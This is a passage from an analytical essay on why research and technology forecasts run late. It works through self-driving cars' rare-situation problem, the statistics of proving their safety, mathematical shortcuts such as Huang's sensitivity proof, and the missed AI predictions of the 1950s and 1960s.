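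After N miles, the chance that the car has never met the r-th type is about e^(−Nc/r²). The chance that the next mile brings a new type is the sum of (c/r²) · e^(−Nc/r²) over all types, which is close to

∫ (c/r²) · e^(−Nc/r²) dr,

with r running from zero to infinity. Substituting u = √(Nc)/r turns this into

√(c/N) · ∫ e^(−u²) du = √(c/N) · √π/2 = 0.69/√N.

| Miles driven | Chance that the next mile brings a new type |
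|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 145 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,450 |
| 100 million | 1 in 14,500 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 145,000 |

If the shares fall as 1/r², each tenfold gain takes a hundred times as many miles. The exponent of 2 is an assumption. If the shares fall as 1/r³, a tenfold gain takes about 32 times as many miles, and if they fall as 1/r^1.5, it takes 1,000 times as many.

Under this model, progress can take much longer than forecast even if the forecaster knows exactly how fast the car has improved so far. Suppose a test fleet drives the same number of miles every year. In the second year its total mileage doubles, so new types become 29% rarer. A forecaster who expects the same 29% drop every year will predict a tenfold gain during the eighth year, but it will take until year 100.

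The final improvements can also be very large. Russell Ong, who used to work on self-driving vehicles, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would relax if the bar were 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. Meeting the higher bar means cutting failures by a factor of 33, which would take about 1,100 times the miles under this model.

Developers can offset the slowdown by growing the fleet. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in early 2023, so its driverless mileage grew about 270-fold in under four years. In the model, that growth makes new situations about 16 times rarer per mile. But if a fleet's weekly and total mileage both grow a hundredfold, it meets ten times as many new situations per week. News reports of strange robotaxi failures could therefore become more frequent even as the cars get safer.

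Simulation can help too, because it lets engineers make dangerous situations much more common than they are on the road. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues developed a method for this in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). But Koopman warns in his slides that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of.

### Proving that the cars are safe

Even a developer that had fixed every edge case would need many miles of driving to prove it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/F, or 275 million miles.

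It takes far more miles to show that a car is somewhat better than a human. If λₕ is the human rate and λₐ the car's true rate, the number of miles is

n = λₐ · ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λₕ − λₐ))².

The two constants set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Kalra and Paddock worked out how long a fleet of 100 cars would need if it drove day and night at 25 miles per hour:

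| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Waymo opened to the public in 2020, more than two years before it announced its first million driverless miles, so the difficulty of proving safety doesn't explain why the first services were late. Kalra told Congress in 2017 that there was no proven, practical way to establish safety before widespread use (*Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*). She recommended starting with small, lower-risk pilots, which is roughly what happened.

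Waymo now has good evidence on injuries. In the 270 million miles to June 2026, it reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, although the research behind it has undergone peer review, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz adds that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

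Other companies have published less useful figures. Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, but gives no human rate for the same roads. Tesla reported no notable incidents in its first 380,000 miles without monitors. Human drivers would average only about 0.3 reported injuries over that distance, so we can learn very little from Tesla's record.

### School buses and a blackout

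In December 2025 Waymo had to recall its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. School buses are common, so they should be one of the first problems developers solve. After the recall, a school district in Austin tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop, without success, according to a Wired report that Koopman cites. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model learns the whole driving task from examples. Once such a model has learned a bad behavior, it can be hard to find training data that corrects it.

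The model above assumes that engineers fix every type of situation the first time a car meets it. Suppose instead that each encounter leads to a working fix only a quarter of the time. This has the same effect as driving a quarter of the miles, so new or unfixed situations are twice as common at any given mileage. Reducing their rate tenfold still takes a hundred times the miles. If some common situation can't be fixed at all, the failure rate never drops below that situation's share.

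Besides training their software, robotaxi companies use remote assistants, people who view the scene through a car's cameras and answer questions the software sends when its confidence is low. This adds another way for the system to fail. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin drove past a stopped school bus, as did three human drivers. The robotaxi did so after a remote assistant had answered a question about whether the bus's signals were active, according to *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026).

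Remote assistance works less well when many cars need help at once. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo cars and blocked traffic across the city. Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The blackout produced so many requests that the answers came too slowly.

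A car that stops when its software is uncertain is unlikely to hurt anyone, so these stoppages are consistent with the low injury rates. But they show that crash rates don't capture all of the remaining difficulty. Averages per mile can also hide the effect of a blackout, which is rare but affects hundreds of cars at once.

### Promotion, regulation, cost, maps and definitions

Some of the forecasts may have been promotion. General Motors and Tesla both announced theirs at events for investors, who had reason to value a company more if it would soon have robotaxis. But the industry has spent tens of billions of dollars on the technology, so most companies probably believed a good part of what they forecast. Promotion or persistent optimism better explains Tesla's forecasts. Musk kept forecasting driverless cars within a year or two for most of a decade, and rare situations can't explain why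 he didn't adjust after the first few misses.

Regulation seems to explain little of the delay:

- US federal vehicle standards didn't address automated driving. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that a car could meet all of them and still drive straight into a wall.
- Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Tesla didn't carry the public there without a monitor until 2026.
- California's permit rules are stricter, and Teslarati gives them as the reason that Tesla's cars still have monitors in the Bay Area. Yet those rules didn't prevent Waymo's 1.5 million driverless rides in September.

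Federal safety standards did limit unusual designs. In 2017 a carmaker could sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year under each exemption from those standards, which would have mattered for a large fleet without steering wheels.

Cost is a good explanation for small fleets, but not for the eight years it took to launch a first service. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reports. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. But Google could easily afford the few hundred cars that a first service needed.

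Waymo's reliance on detailed maps limits where its cars can go, which helps explain why they can't drive themselves everywhere. Mapping seems to be less of an obstacle to expansion now. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was adding all 250 or so square miles within a week, though it may have started mapping them much earlier.

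How late a forecast looks depends partly on what counts as self-driving. Waymo launched a paid service in December 2018, but most of its cars still had safety drivers. In early 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint* counted 200 Tesla "robotaxis", which carried safety monitors in both areas where they operated. Counting cars with safety drivers or monitors as self-driving makes Waymo's delay about two years shorter and Tesla's less than a year shorter. If a car that needs remote assistants doesn't count as driverless, none of these companies has delivered one. Koopman argues that robotaxis aren't currently viable without such assistants, except under very restricted conditions.

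### Can learned models handle situations they haven't met?

The 1/√N calculation treats every type of situation as a separate problem. A learned driving model might do better than it predicts, because training on one situation can also prepare the model for similar ones. For example, a car that has learned to avoid a mattress on the road can probably avoid a sofa.

Suppose each fix also covers nine other types of situation that are about equally common. This has the same effect as driving ten times as many miles, so unfamiliar situations become about three times rarer (√10). But making them another ten times rarer still takes a hundred times the miles. That ratio would fall only if the model generalised more widely as situations became rarer.

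Recent expansion is good evidence that learned models generalise to some extent. Google and Waymo needed eleven years to open the first public driverless service, but Waymo grew from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities in October. This would hardly be possible if engineers had to start from scratch in each city. Tesla's expansion to eight cities is further evidence, and Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) treats it as a sign that the software transfers to new places.

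Most driving in a new city is in ordinary traffic, though, so opening a service there provides little evidence about how the cars handle rare situations. Tesla's million miles are also too few to include many of them. The school-bus failures are evidence against broad generalisation, since extra examples didn't reliably fix the cars' behaviour even in a familiar situation. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues more generally that these systems can't understand context or unobserved factors as a person would.

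Developers are trying to train their models on a wider range of situations. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI to create training material for rare failures. Koopman expects this to help but not to be enough. He thinks developers are "easily a decade away" from catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all.

Waymo's published safety comparison covers only five metropolitan areas. Results from its newer cities would be a better test of generalisation, especially if Waymo also reported how often its cars there stopped or needed a remote assistant.

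## Can surprises in research shorten the path as well as lengthen it?

Surprises can shorten research when there is more than one way to reach the goal being forecast. The argument for expecting only delays is that a step can take arbitrarily long but can't take less than zero time, and that a necessary step nobody listed adds time however quickly the team finishes it.

This argument assumes the plan is the only way to reach the goal. If several routes lead there, the fastest one determines the finish date, so a route that nobody listed can bring the date forward and at worst makes no difference.

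### The fastest of several routes

If step s takes time t_s, the time to reach the goal is

min_r ( Σ_{s in r} t_s ),

the smallest total over all the routes r. A hidden step adds a term to one of the sums, so the result rises or stays the same. An unlisted route gives the minimum one more total to choose from, so the result falls or stays the same.

Suppose there are k independent routes and the time for each is exponential with mean T. The chance that all of them are still unfinished at time t is

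(e^(−t/T))^k = e^(−kt/T),

which is an exponential with mean T/k. Five routes of 20 years each would take four years on average. If every route first has to pass through the same step, with a mean of B years, the expected time is B + T/k instead. In the table, a single route takes 20 years on average in both columns, but in the second column ten of those years are a shared first step:

| Independent routes | Nothing shared | Ten years shared |
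|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 11 years |

When every route depends on the same earlier step, adding routes cannot bring the average below ten years. If the time for that step is heavy-tailed, the total time is too, however many routes follow it.

The T/k result also assumes that people pursue every route at full speed. If one team divides its time equally among five routes, each takes five times as long, and the expected time to the first success is 20 years again. So unlisted routes matter most when someone else is already working on them.

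Suppose a forecaster lists one route with a mean of 20 years and doesn't know about a rival group whose route has a mean of 60. The two rates add to 1/20 + 1/60 = 1/15, so the expected time is 15 years. If her own route also has a hidden step with an exponential time averaging 7.5 years, the expected time is back to exactly 20. The two surprises cancel on average, but an obstacle can add 200 years to a 20-year forecast, while a shortcut can take off at most 20.

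### The Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. He thought the two errors could be useful together, because people who doubt their inventiveness would never start a hard project if they knew how hard it was. In his account, a "Hiding Hand" that conceals the difficulties gets them to take on projects they can complete.

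His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. It opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from nearby bamboo forests. Then the bamboo flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The mill imported pulp for a while, set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across the region, and began testing other fast-growing plants.

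The mill had lost its planned source of raw material and found others. These saved the mill but did not put it ahead of schedule, and two of Hirschman's other examples, in Peru and Uruguay, were long delayed. His claim is about whether a project turns out to be worthwhile, not whether it finishes early.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They reasoned that if ingenuity usually makes up for unexpected difficulties, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. On average, costs were 39% above estimates and benefits 10% below. Only 327 projects had data on both. In 22% of these, the ratio of actual to estimated value was higher for benefits than for costs, as Hirschman's principle would predict. They assigned the other 78% to a "Malevolent Hiding Hand", which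 conceals difficulties that nobody overcomes.

This way of counting puts every project in one of two groups, even those with no unexpected costs. A bridge that came in 10% under budget but carried 15% less traffic than forecast would count as malevolent.

Lepenies (2018) argued that the statistical method was at fault, not Hirschman's principle. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man because it left out problem-solving, unintended effects, and costs and benefits over a project's whole life. The test measured benefits by first-year use, such as traffic on a road. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had defended this by pointing out that projects with disappointing first years tended to disappoint later too.

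Ika's own study covered 161 projects financed by the World Bank. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, later examined 43 dams and estimated their benefits over 40 years of operation. The three studies reached very different results:

| Study | Projects | Hiding Hand | Malevolent Hiding Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
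| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 | 33% | 21% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100% because those studies counted only projects that had run into trouble. Of the 23 dams that went well over budget, 14 still produced more value than they cost.

Ika's figures are the weakest of the three. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) objected that they came from supervisors who recalled a project and rated it on a seven-point scale. Four of the seven ratings counted as success, so even random answers would have classed most projects as successes. Flyvbjerg also noted that the Karnaphuli mill itself later failed.

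The study of dams is better, but a dam can be worthwhile despite an overrun even if nobody was inventive. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins valued the electricity at what fossil-fuel plants would have cost to build and run, so higher fuel prices also made the dams look more successful. They caution that World Bank projects probably get more careful appraisal than most.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's averages are fairly strong evidence that ingenuity doesn't usually make up for overruns in large construction projects, but they are much weaker evidence about research. None of the three studies tested whether projects finished early. The plan for a railway is also nearly fixed, since its builders can't switch to a different way of moving passengers halfway through construction.

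### Short proofs of old conjectures

Mathematicians can switch routes because any valid proof will do. One example is the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has four properties, such as colour and shape, and each property has three possible values. Three cards form a set if their values for each property are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest one has 20 cards. Mathematicians wanted to know how fast this maximum grows as the number of properties, n, increases in a deck of 3ⁿ cards.

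By 2012 the best upper bound was roughly 3ⁿ divided by slightly more than n. It came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves, and the obvious way forward was to refine that analysis. In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach published a different method, based on polynomials, for a related problem. Within about two weeks, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had each adapted it to cap sets, proving that the maximum grows more slowly than 2.756ⁿ. For n = 100, 2.756ⁿ is about 4,800 times smaller than 3ⁿ, while the older bound was little more than 100 times smaller.

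Terence Tao's version of the argument is short. Write each card as n numbers from 0 to 2, and do all arithmetic with remainders after division by 3. Three different cards x, y and z form a set exactly when x + y + z = 0. The product of

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)²

over all n properties is 1 when x + y + z = 0 and 0 otherwise. Inside a cap set, it is therefore 1 only if x, y and z are the same card. Such a function needs at least as many simple pieces as the cap set has cards, where a simple piece is a function of one card times a function of the other two. But the product has degree 2n, so each of its terms has degree at most 2n/3 in x, y or z. This limits the number of pieces to three times the number of low-degree monomials (products of the variables, each with an exponent of at most 2). For SET there are 15 of these, so the bound is 45 cards. That is far above the true maximum of 20, but the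 bound becomes much more useful as n grows.

The polynomial method bypassed the finer Fourier analysis. The exact growth rate remained open, since the largest cap sets known in 2016 grew only at about 2.22ⁿ. The method also didn't solve the older problem of how many whole numbers up to N one can choose with no three equally spaced. Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka made a comparable advance on that problem in 2023, using a different method.

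The sensitivity conjecture has an even shorter proof. It concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The sensitivity of such a function is the largest number of bits in any one string that would each change the output if flipped alone. Block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits in any one string such that flipping all the bits in any one group would change the output. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity. After almost thirty years of attempts, the best upper bound on block sensitivity was still exponential in sensitivity.

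Hao Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved it through a question about cubes. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and it is possible to choose half of them so that no two are neighbours. Huang showed that if you choose even one more than half, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. The proof has three steps:

1. Make a square table with a row and a column for each corner. Put 1 or −1 in the entries for neighbouring corners and 0 everywhere else, with the signs arranged so that the table, multiplied by itself as a matrix, gives n times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how much a matrix stretches certain vectors) are then √n, and the other half are −√n.
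2. Delete the rows and columns of the corners that weren't chosen. This removes fewer than half of them, so by a theorem of Cauchy's the largest remaining eigenvalue is still at least √n.
3. The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has, so that number is also at least √n.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages* (2019), the computer scientist Claire Mathieu had expected the proof of such an old and famous problem to be very long or very deep. Huang's proof bypassed at least one harder-looking subproblem. Drucker (2017) had pointed out in *A Note on a Communication Game* that a strong enough lower bound for a certain two-player game would settle the cube question, but Huang did not need that bound. The exact relationship between sensitivity and block sensitivity remained open, because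 Huang proved that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of sensitivity, while the worst example known in 2019 reached only about the square.

The short proof didn't come early, though. Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had connected the conjecture to cubes in 1992, and *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) included the cube question in its survey. Huang told The Emory Wheel that his tools had existed "maybe for 20 to 30 years". If someone in 1992 had forecast a proof by 2005, the proof would have come 14 years late. A two-page proof can take decades to find, so a proof's length is a poor guide to how long the search took. This also applies to the short solutions that AI systems have found to a few Erdős problems.

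### Learning from data instead of solving the parts

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. One way to predict the shape was to simulate the physics, which required modelling the forces between atoms accurately and then searching an enormous number of possible arrangements for the one with the lowest energy. AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, bypassed both subproblems by learning from about 170,000 known structures and comparing each protein with its evolutionary relatives. Amino acids that touch tend to change together as a protein evolves, so these comparisons give clues to its shape. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement.

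AlphaFold 2 did not explain how a protein folds into its shape, and it revealed little about how proteins move or how a single mutation changes them. It also needed the known structures, which biologists had been collecting in a public database since 1971. In the formula B + T/k, collecting them was part of B for anyone who wanted to learn from data, so a better learning method in 1980 wouldn't have helped much.

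Something similar happened in computer vision. Researchers used to design features by hand, such as edges and corners, and train a classifier on them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network directly on 1.2 million labelled images. In a competition that year, the correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network removed the need to design features by hand, but it still needed the labelled images, and unusual scenes remained difficult, including the rare situations that delayed self-driving cars.

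In speech recognition, Awni Hannun and colleagues bypassed the phoneme dictionary, a hand-made list of the sounds in each word. For their 2014 system, Deep Speech, they trained a network to turn sound directly into letters. They still used a separate model of which words tend to follow each other, and they had to deal with background noise and collect thousands of hours of recordings.

### Plans and goals

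Surprises mostly delay a fixed plan, but they can either delay or speed up progress toward a goal that anyone may reach by any method, such as proving a conjecture. For example, officials forecast that Livermore's laser would achieve ignition by 2012. Some steps might have gone faster than expected, but the team couldn't replace the whole route, and a better fusion method elsewhere couldn't have made that laser succeed sooner.

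Whether a surprise shortens or lengthens the path depends on how the forecast is worded. The forecast "A computer will predict protein structures accurately" came true in 2020, but a forecast that a computer would do this by simulating the folding would still have been unfulfilled.

Adding extra time for hidden subproblems therefore suits a forecast for a fixed plan. If a forecaster adds that time when forecasting a goal but doesn't allow for routes she hasn't listed, her date may be too late. The durations of similar past goals already include both kinds of surprise, as long as she also counts the goals that nobody has reached yet.

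Finding out which kind of surprise dominates would require median forecasts made in advance, some for plans and some for goals, with unfinished cases kept in the count. For each goal, the data should also include whether the forecaster had listed the method that succeeded. If shortcuts dominate, more than half of the goals should be reached before their forecast dates, often by unlisted methods. If obstacles dominate, most goals should be late, as plans usually are. With 100 forecasts of each kind, the shares finished early would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

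Famous breakthroughs can't replace such a collection, because people remember them for being surprising. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 problems have a surprisingly short solution, and journalists write about all 20 but only one in a hundred of the others. Two thirds of the stories would be about shortcuts, although only 2% of the problems had one. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein accuse Hirschman of a similar mistake, which they compare to studying only successful entrepreneurs, finding that most are optimists, and concluding that optimism leads to success.

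The proofs and learned systems described here have the same problem, because they are well known only because the shortcut worked. Memory can also hide both kinds of surprise. Hirschman observed that people who stumble through unexpected difficulties tend to describe them later as though they had foreseen them. Forecasts with a recorded date avoid both problems, which is one reason to look at AI milestones. Some of these arrived earlier than forecasters expected.

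## Do heavy tails explain why early AI schedules failed?

Heavy tails aren't needed to explain why early AI forecasts failed, and the forecasts are too few and too closely related to show whether difficulty was heavy-tailed. The forecasts are also poor evidence about the effect of adding up steps, because those that gave dates for major achievements didn't list any steps, and the plan that did list steps covered only one summer.

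### Four statements from 1955 to 1967

| Statement | Kind | Listed steps | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Funding request with an aspiration | None, only seven topics | Summer 1956 | Fell short of an organiser's hopes |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 speech | Four dated forecasts | None | 1967 | Chess in 1997, others disputable |
| Summer Vision Project, 1966 | Staffing plan with monthly goals | Ten | August 1966 | Vision research continued for decades |
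| Minsky, 1967 | Loosely dated forecast | None | About 1992 to 1997 | Not met by then |

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten people for two months. They hoped to make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They gave no date for a finished AI. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, one officer at the foundation doubted that funds would be available for such a visionary project.

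Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived at the workshop partway through the summer with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They had started work on it the previous autumn. It was the only substantial program anyone demonstrated there, according to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*. McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy).

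Simon and Newell made much bolder claims in a speech that Simon gave in 1957 and they published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
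- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon and Newell based the predictions on a handful of recent programs and the pace of research. They warned that successful examples were "still very few".

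IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took about forty years instead of ten, an overrun ratio of 4. The ratio for the theorem is about the same if we count the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996. But people had posed that conjecture, so the program didn't discover the theorem. The outcomes of the other two predictions depend on which critics and theories we count. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

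Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast fell due between 1992 and 1997. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage (2001). If the problem is still unsolved in 2026, the forecast is a censored case with an overrun ratio of at least 2. Minsky did not break the forecast into steps, and he wrote in the book's preface that methods were developing too fast for anyone to interpolate usefully from the results.

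### Chess: a requirement that nobody listed

Simon and Newell expected computers to play chess with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing promising moves as a person does. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early AI researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won without solving that problem, using specialised chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and its victory revealed little about how to make computers do anything else.

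This route needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1957. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) means examining about 35^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. At best it reduces the number to roughly 35^(d/2), so looking one move further ahead takes about six (√35) times as much computing.

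If computers double in speed every two years, the sixfold gain needed for each extra move of depth takes about five years. Forty years of doubling gives a gain of about a million, enough for only eight extra moves. Someone who knew in 1957 how deep a program had to search could therefore have forecast a wait of several decades without assuming a heavy tail. But the early researchers thought computing power was a minor problem. McCarthy and colleagues had written that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

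Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. They think people are quite good at predicting grind. Chess doesn't fit that view well, because much of the progress came from faster machines, yet Simon and Newell's forecast was still thirty years too early. They were forecasting a different kind of progress from the kind that succeeded.

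### Vision: ten listed subproblems

In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a short memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, proposing to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert, 1966). People now sometimes remember it as a more ambitious plan to solve vision in a summer. Jayatilaka (2023), in *The summer vision project*, for example, describes it as a plan to solve most open problems in computer vision.

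For July, Papert wanted a program that could analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to more complex surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups. He divided the work into ten parts and assigned most of them to named people:

- Some would write functions to measure colour and texture and use them to propose regions of the picture.
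- Others would trace the boundary of each region and describe its curves and surfaces.
- A last group would identify objects by matching these descriptions with models of known objects.

Papert assigned Leslie Lamport to keep track of the regions, and Lamport evidently did so. In *Summer Vision Programs*, he says he has no memory of a document that appears to describe the programs he wrote that summer.

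Papert had chosen vision partly because people could work on its parts independently, but that turned out to be a weak point. By 1970 the vision chapter in Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* was subtitled "Toward Heterarchical Programs", meaning programs whose parts consult each other instead of running in a fixed order. Papert had partly foreseen this, since his memo says that separating objects from the background and describing their surfaces can't be done independently in practice. But none of the ten parts was to make the others work together on cluttered, real scenes.

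The neural network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 skipped much of Papert's list because it learned its own features. It also needed labelled images, which weren't on the list. It met only his final goal, naming objects, because it labelled whole pictures without dividing them into objects and background.

The memo was a plan for one summer, so it would be a mistake to score it as a two-month forecast of a much larger achievement that took 46 years. Doing so would give an overrun ratio of 276, which would make a dataset containing it seem to have a very heavy tail.

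### How surprising are four late forecasts?

If four forecasts are calibrated medians with independent errors, the chance that all four run late is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Bad luck is therefore a possible but weak explanation for why the four statements failed.

The errors were not independent. Minsky helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and by 1968 he and Papert were running the MIT group together. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. These researchers also shared assumptions about hardware. Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 phone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

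Suppose each forecast's error is C + E, where all four forecasts share the same C but each has its own E, and these five numbers are drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero. A forecast is late when its error is positive, so all four are late only if −C is smaller than every E. Since −C is equally likely to have any rank among the five numbers, the chance is 1 in 5. If the four errors were identical, it would be 1 in 2. The four statements therefore provide less evidence than four independent observations would, and even less because they were chosen as famous failures.

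The forecasts may not have been medians either. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so their ten years could have been the most likely time. If completion times were lognormal with σ = 1, a project would have an 84% chance of taking longer than its most likely time. Four independent forecasts of this kind would have about a 50% chance of all being late.

The size of the chess overrun doesn't point to a heavy tail. If ten years had been a correct median, the chance of taking more than forty would have been:

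| Distribution of times | Chance of exceeding four times the median |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 8% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 13% |

A fourfold overrun is somewhat unlikely under all three distributions, including the exponential, which has no heavy tail. If the ten-year forecast was too short to begin with, as the arithmetic of chess search suggests, we don't need any of these distributions to explain the overrun.

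### Hidden subproblems, optimism and incentive

If hidden subproblems caused the delays, we'd expect early successes to reveal new work and forecasters to postpone their predicted dates as they learned more. Both happened. The Logic Theorist proved a few simple theorems, but its searches soon became far too slow, according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how, after the first burst of programs, Newell worked increasingly on overcoming their limitations and inflexibility.

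In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1½, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. If he meant roughly the same machine, his central date moved 15 years later in 11 years, so the machine went from 20 years away to 24.

If optimism explains the early schedules, people who had the same evidence but were less attached to the research should have forecast later dates. Some such people were skeptical. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for rapid progress in 1961 and asked, "Will I live so long?" In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess expert recalls laughing at the chess prediction because he had seen articles about the program behind it and knew too much about chess.

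Claude Shannon is the most interesting sceptic because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. In 1963 he added that first-rate translation would require some notion of meaning, which might take a long time. So at least some of the missing work was foreseeable. Muehlhauser thinks that after more than 40 hours of study he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce than to Simon and Minsky, but he admits that this is hard to know in hindsight. We also hear about these sceptics partly because they were right.

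The Dartmouth proposal was a direct request for money, yet it made the most modest claim about AI as a whole. If incentives explained the bold predictions, we would expect the opposite. Simon's private defence of his predictions forty years later also suggests that he believed them, though by then he had a reputation to protect. However, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

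Incentives can also make researchers more cautious in public. In 1972 a group of them met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence and said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding.

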